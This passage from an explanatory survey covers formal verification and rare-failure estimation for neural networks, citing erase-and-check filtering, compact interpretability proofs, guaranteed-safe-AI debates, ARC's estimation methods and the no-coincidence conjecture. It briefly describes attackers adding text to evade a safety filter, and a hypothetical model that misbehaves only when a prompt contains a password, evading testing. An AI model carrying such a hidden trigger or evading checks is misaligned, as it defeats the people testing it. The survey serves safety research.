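Even so, the certified rates are low for more realistic tasks. One model sorts small pictures of clothes into ten types and gets 70.8% right. When every pixel could change by up to 0.02, the standard method certified 5.6% of the pictures and the new one 14.0%. At 0.03, the rates were 0% and 5.8%. The model may well classify many of the other pictures correctly under every such change, but the verifier can't prove it. Each model has a single transformer block, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the reported results come from ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds.

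Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that existing guarantees for large language models concern something other than the network's own computation. One method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on a prompt and on copies with parts erased. If the filter would catch a harmful request, the method will still catch that request after an attacker adds a limited amount of text, because one of the copies is the original request. As with the output judge described earlier, the guarantee covers the filter, not the language model's weights.

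Researchers could also verify a simpler program that stands in for a transformer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this with C-RASP, a small programming language that can count symbols in a text and compare the counts. One program checks whether brackets match by counting them and checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The paper's tool can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, of any length. It took at most five minutes to find and verify each test program. But the tool learns programs from examples, not from a transformer's weights. To apply a proof to a particular transformer, someone would still have to show that the transformer and the program always agree.

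### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small one-layer transformers they trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all of them.

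A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. Attention concentrates on the largest number, and the remaining weights copy that number to the output. The proof can therefore group inputs that share features, such as their largest and second-largest numbers, and check only the worst case in each group. This reduces the number of cases from about 64^4 to closer to 64^3, or 262,144. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful.

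The shorter proofs were also somewhat less accurate, because the explanation never fits the weights perfectly. Suppose it leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which could move the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, their sum will typically be about 0.3 in size. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a sum of 10. Gross and colleagues identify such errors, which have no structure and build up through the model, as a key obstacle to extending the method. These transformers have on the order of 10,000 weights, and the problem gets worse as networks grow.

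Verifiers can also check researchers' explanations of larger networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. They give the same input to the network and to a copy in which the activations outside the circuit are fixed, then use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. A second kind of certificate lets those activations take any values they could reach for inputs in the given range.

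In experiments on vision models that verification researchers often use as benchmarks, circuits found the usual way, by testing on samples, could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can seem minimal when it isn't. Suppose a network's output should equal one input bit, B, and a circuit has three components, which output B, A and A. The circuit combines them with exclusive or, in which equal bits cancel. Removing any single component makes the circuit wrong, so a researcher might conclude that all three are necessary. But the circuit still gives the right answer if she removes both copies of A. Their algorithms can guarantee several degrees of minimality, and the stronger guarantees take more computation.

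### Provably safe AI and the world outside the proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that basing AI safety on proofs is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Proofs are difficult to find, so they would have powerful AI systems find them and a small, trusted program check them. Because they don't expect to verify huge networks directly, they would use interpretability tools to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

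*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

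In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proving what a system will output doesn't prove what will happen in the world. Suppose a verifier proves that an insulin pump's controller never orders more than two units an hour. The patient may still come to harm if a valve sticks, or if two units is too much after a missed meal. To rule this out, the proof would need an accurate model of the pump, the patient and the patient's day. For a general-purpose agent on the internet, it would need to model much more, including how people will react.

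Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a world model, so the dispute is about how good such models can become. Dickson's objection is much weaker when the property concerns software. To prove that a program can never write to a protected file, a developer has to model only the computer. As with the read-only test files, nobody has to understand the agent's network, though such a proof provides little information about what the agent does with the permissions it has.

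### How much a million clean tests rule out

A developer who can't prove that a failure never happens may settle for knowing that it is rare. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

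By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in a million after a million trials without a failure. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, and the result would apply only if the trials resembled real use.

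Because a language model samples its tokens, it has some probability of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, and researchers can often estimate that probability even when it is tiny. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues use these estimates to get more information from each test. They extrapolate from the prompts with the highest probabilities to larger numbers of prompts.

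Suppose, for example, that the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a chance of 10^−1.5, or about 3%, and the worst of a million about 18%. A developer could make this forecast without having observed any harmful answers.

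The forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. The researchers made them for full-size Claude models, which are far larger than any network covered by the proofs in this section. However, the method gets information about a network only by running it, and it assumes that the most dangerous prompts after deployment will continue a trend visible in the tested ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, its behaviour on other prompts may show no trend.

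### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

If the structure of a network reveals why a failure is rare, a developer may be able to work out its probability without waiting for it to happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. The Center, a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, imagines a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds once in a million outputs, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

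$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs to find this, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. The estimate depends heavily on the analysis being right. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with up to four layers. Each output was a single token that the model chose on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. One approach, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects for that selection. Another records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates from it how often the token would appear. Both did better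 than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

The main result so far comes from Wu (a different Wu), Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method resembles interval bound propagation, except that it carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of a range. To apply it to the toy network from earlier, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference also follows a bell curve, with variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of its positive part as 0.56. So $a$ and $b$ each average 0.56 and $y$ averages 1.13, which we calculated without drawing any samples.

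The next layer's average output is harder to estimate because it depends on how $y$ is spread out. The true variance of $y$ is 0.73. Treating $a$ and $b$ as independent would give 1.36, because it ignores the fact that whenever one is positive, the other is zero. Also, $y$ is never negative, but a bell curve with the right mean and variance would give it about a 9% chance of being negative.

The researchers therefore track quantities called cumulants, which describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Tracking more of them usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

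The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the paper, the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

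The advantage is larger for rare outputs. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would include no such output about 99% of the time.

The result is an estimate, not a bound. Its accuracy is an average over many random networks, so the true rate for a particular network could be much higher. A larger limitation is that these networks have random weights, as networks do before training, when they can't do anything useful. Training can make particular higher-order patterns very important, and the method can't identify which ones to track. The researchers hope to supply "advice" that identifies these patterns and changes a little with each training step.

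If this worked, developers could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that had never occurred in its training data, by reducing the calculated probability of that event. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used only calculated estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This succeeded, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the estimates for random networks.

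### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The hope of extending these estimates to every network depends on the belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. Suppose a first calculation from a network's structure puts its average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1. The kind of estimator the Center wants would change its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs. With 2^n possible inputs, it would put the average at 100/2^n, which is almost zero when n is large, until it was given a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This is sensible only if such a reason exists whenever the network does output 1 everywhere.

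The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every logic gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits.

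Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits and outputs $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice π, such that:

1. For every $C$ that has the property $P(C)$, there is some π, with a length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,π)=1$.
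2. For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such π exists.

$P(C)$ corresponds to the outrageous coincidence. If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 such cases are expected. The chance of there being none, as $P(C)$ requires, is about $e^{-2^n}$, or $10^{-445}$. But some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The advice would describe this kind of structure, and $V$ would check it.

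The advice doesn't have to be a proof. $V$ may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. If the conjecture required 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The 99% requirement avoids this main obstacle to short proofs, but a developer who relied on such an explanation would be accepting some risk of error.

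Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that the conjecture, combined with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain wide neural networks as a setting for the conjecture, which would bring it closer to the systems people want to understand. If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center might lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction.

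Even if true, the conjecture guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding one could take too much computation. *Competing with sampling* therefore proposes building up the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. A company could try this while training its own model, but someone who had only the finished weights would lack the training history and might be unable to recover the explanation.

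### Networks with a few hundred weights

Trained networks are much harder to explain than random ones, even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The center's researchers have worked mostly on models trained to read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They want to calculate each model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by sampling with the same amount of computation.

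They managed this easily for a model with ten weights that reads only two numbers. The model gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they would have to be exactly equal to guarantee it, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The model therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost identical. The researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. Confirming it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

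The next model has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the model.

One model has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but researchers haven't been able to calculate from its weights how often it will be wrong. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a group that leaves one number out. Extending this idea, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's remaining neurons have many strong connections, and the small errors in the explanation add up. They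 say that matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described this target as surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

The same research group can therefore estimate the average output of a random network with 330,000 weights better than sampling can, but can't yet beat sampling at estimating the accuracy of a trained network with 432 weights. In a wide random network, many small, unrelated effects average out, so a few summary numbers describe them well. Training replaces some of that randomness with specific arrangements of weights that do the task, and an estimate has to account for each important arrangement.
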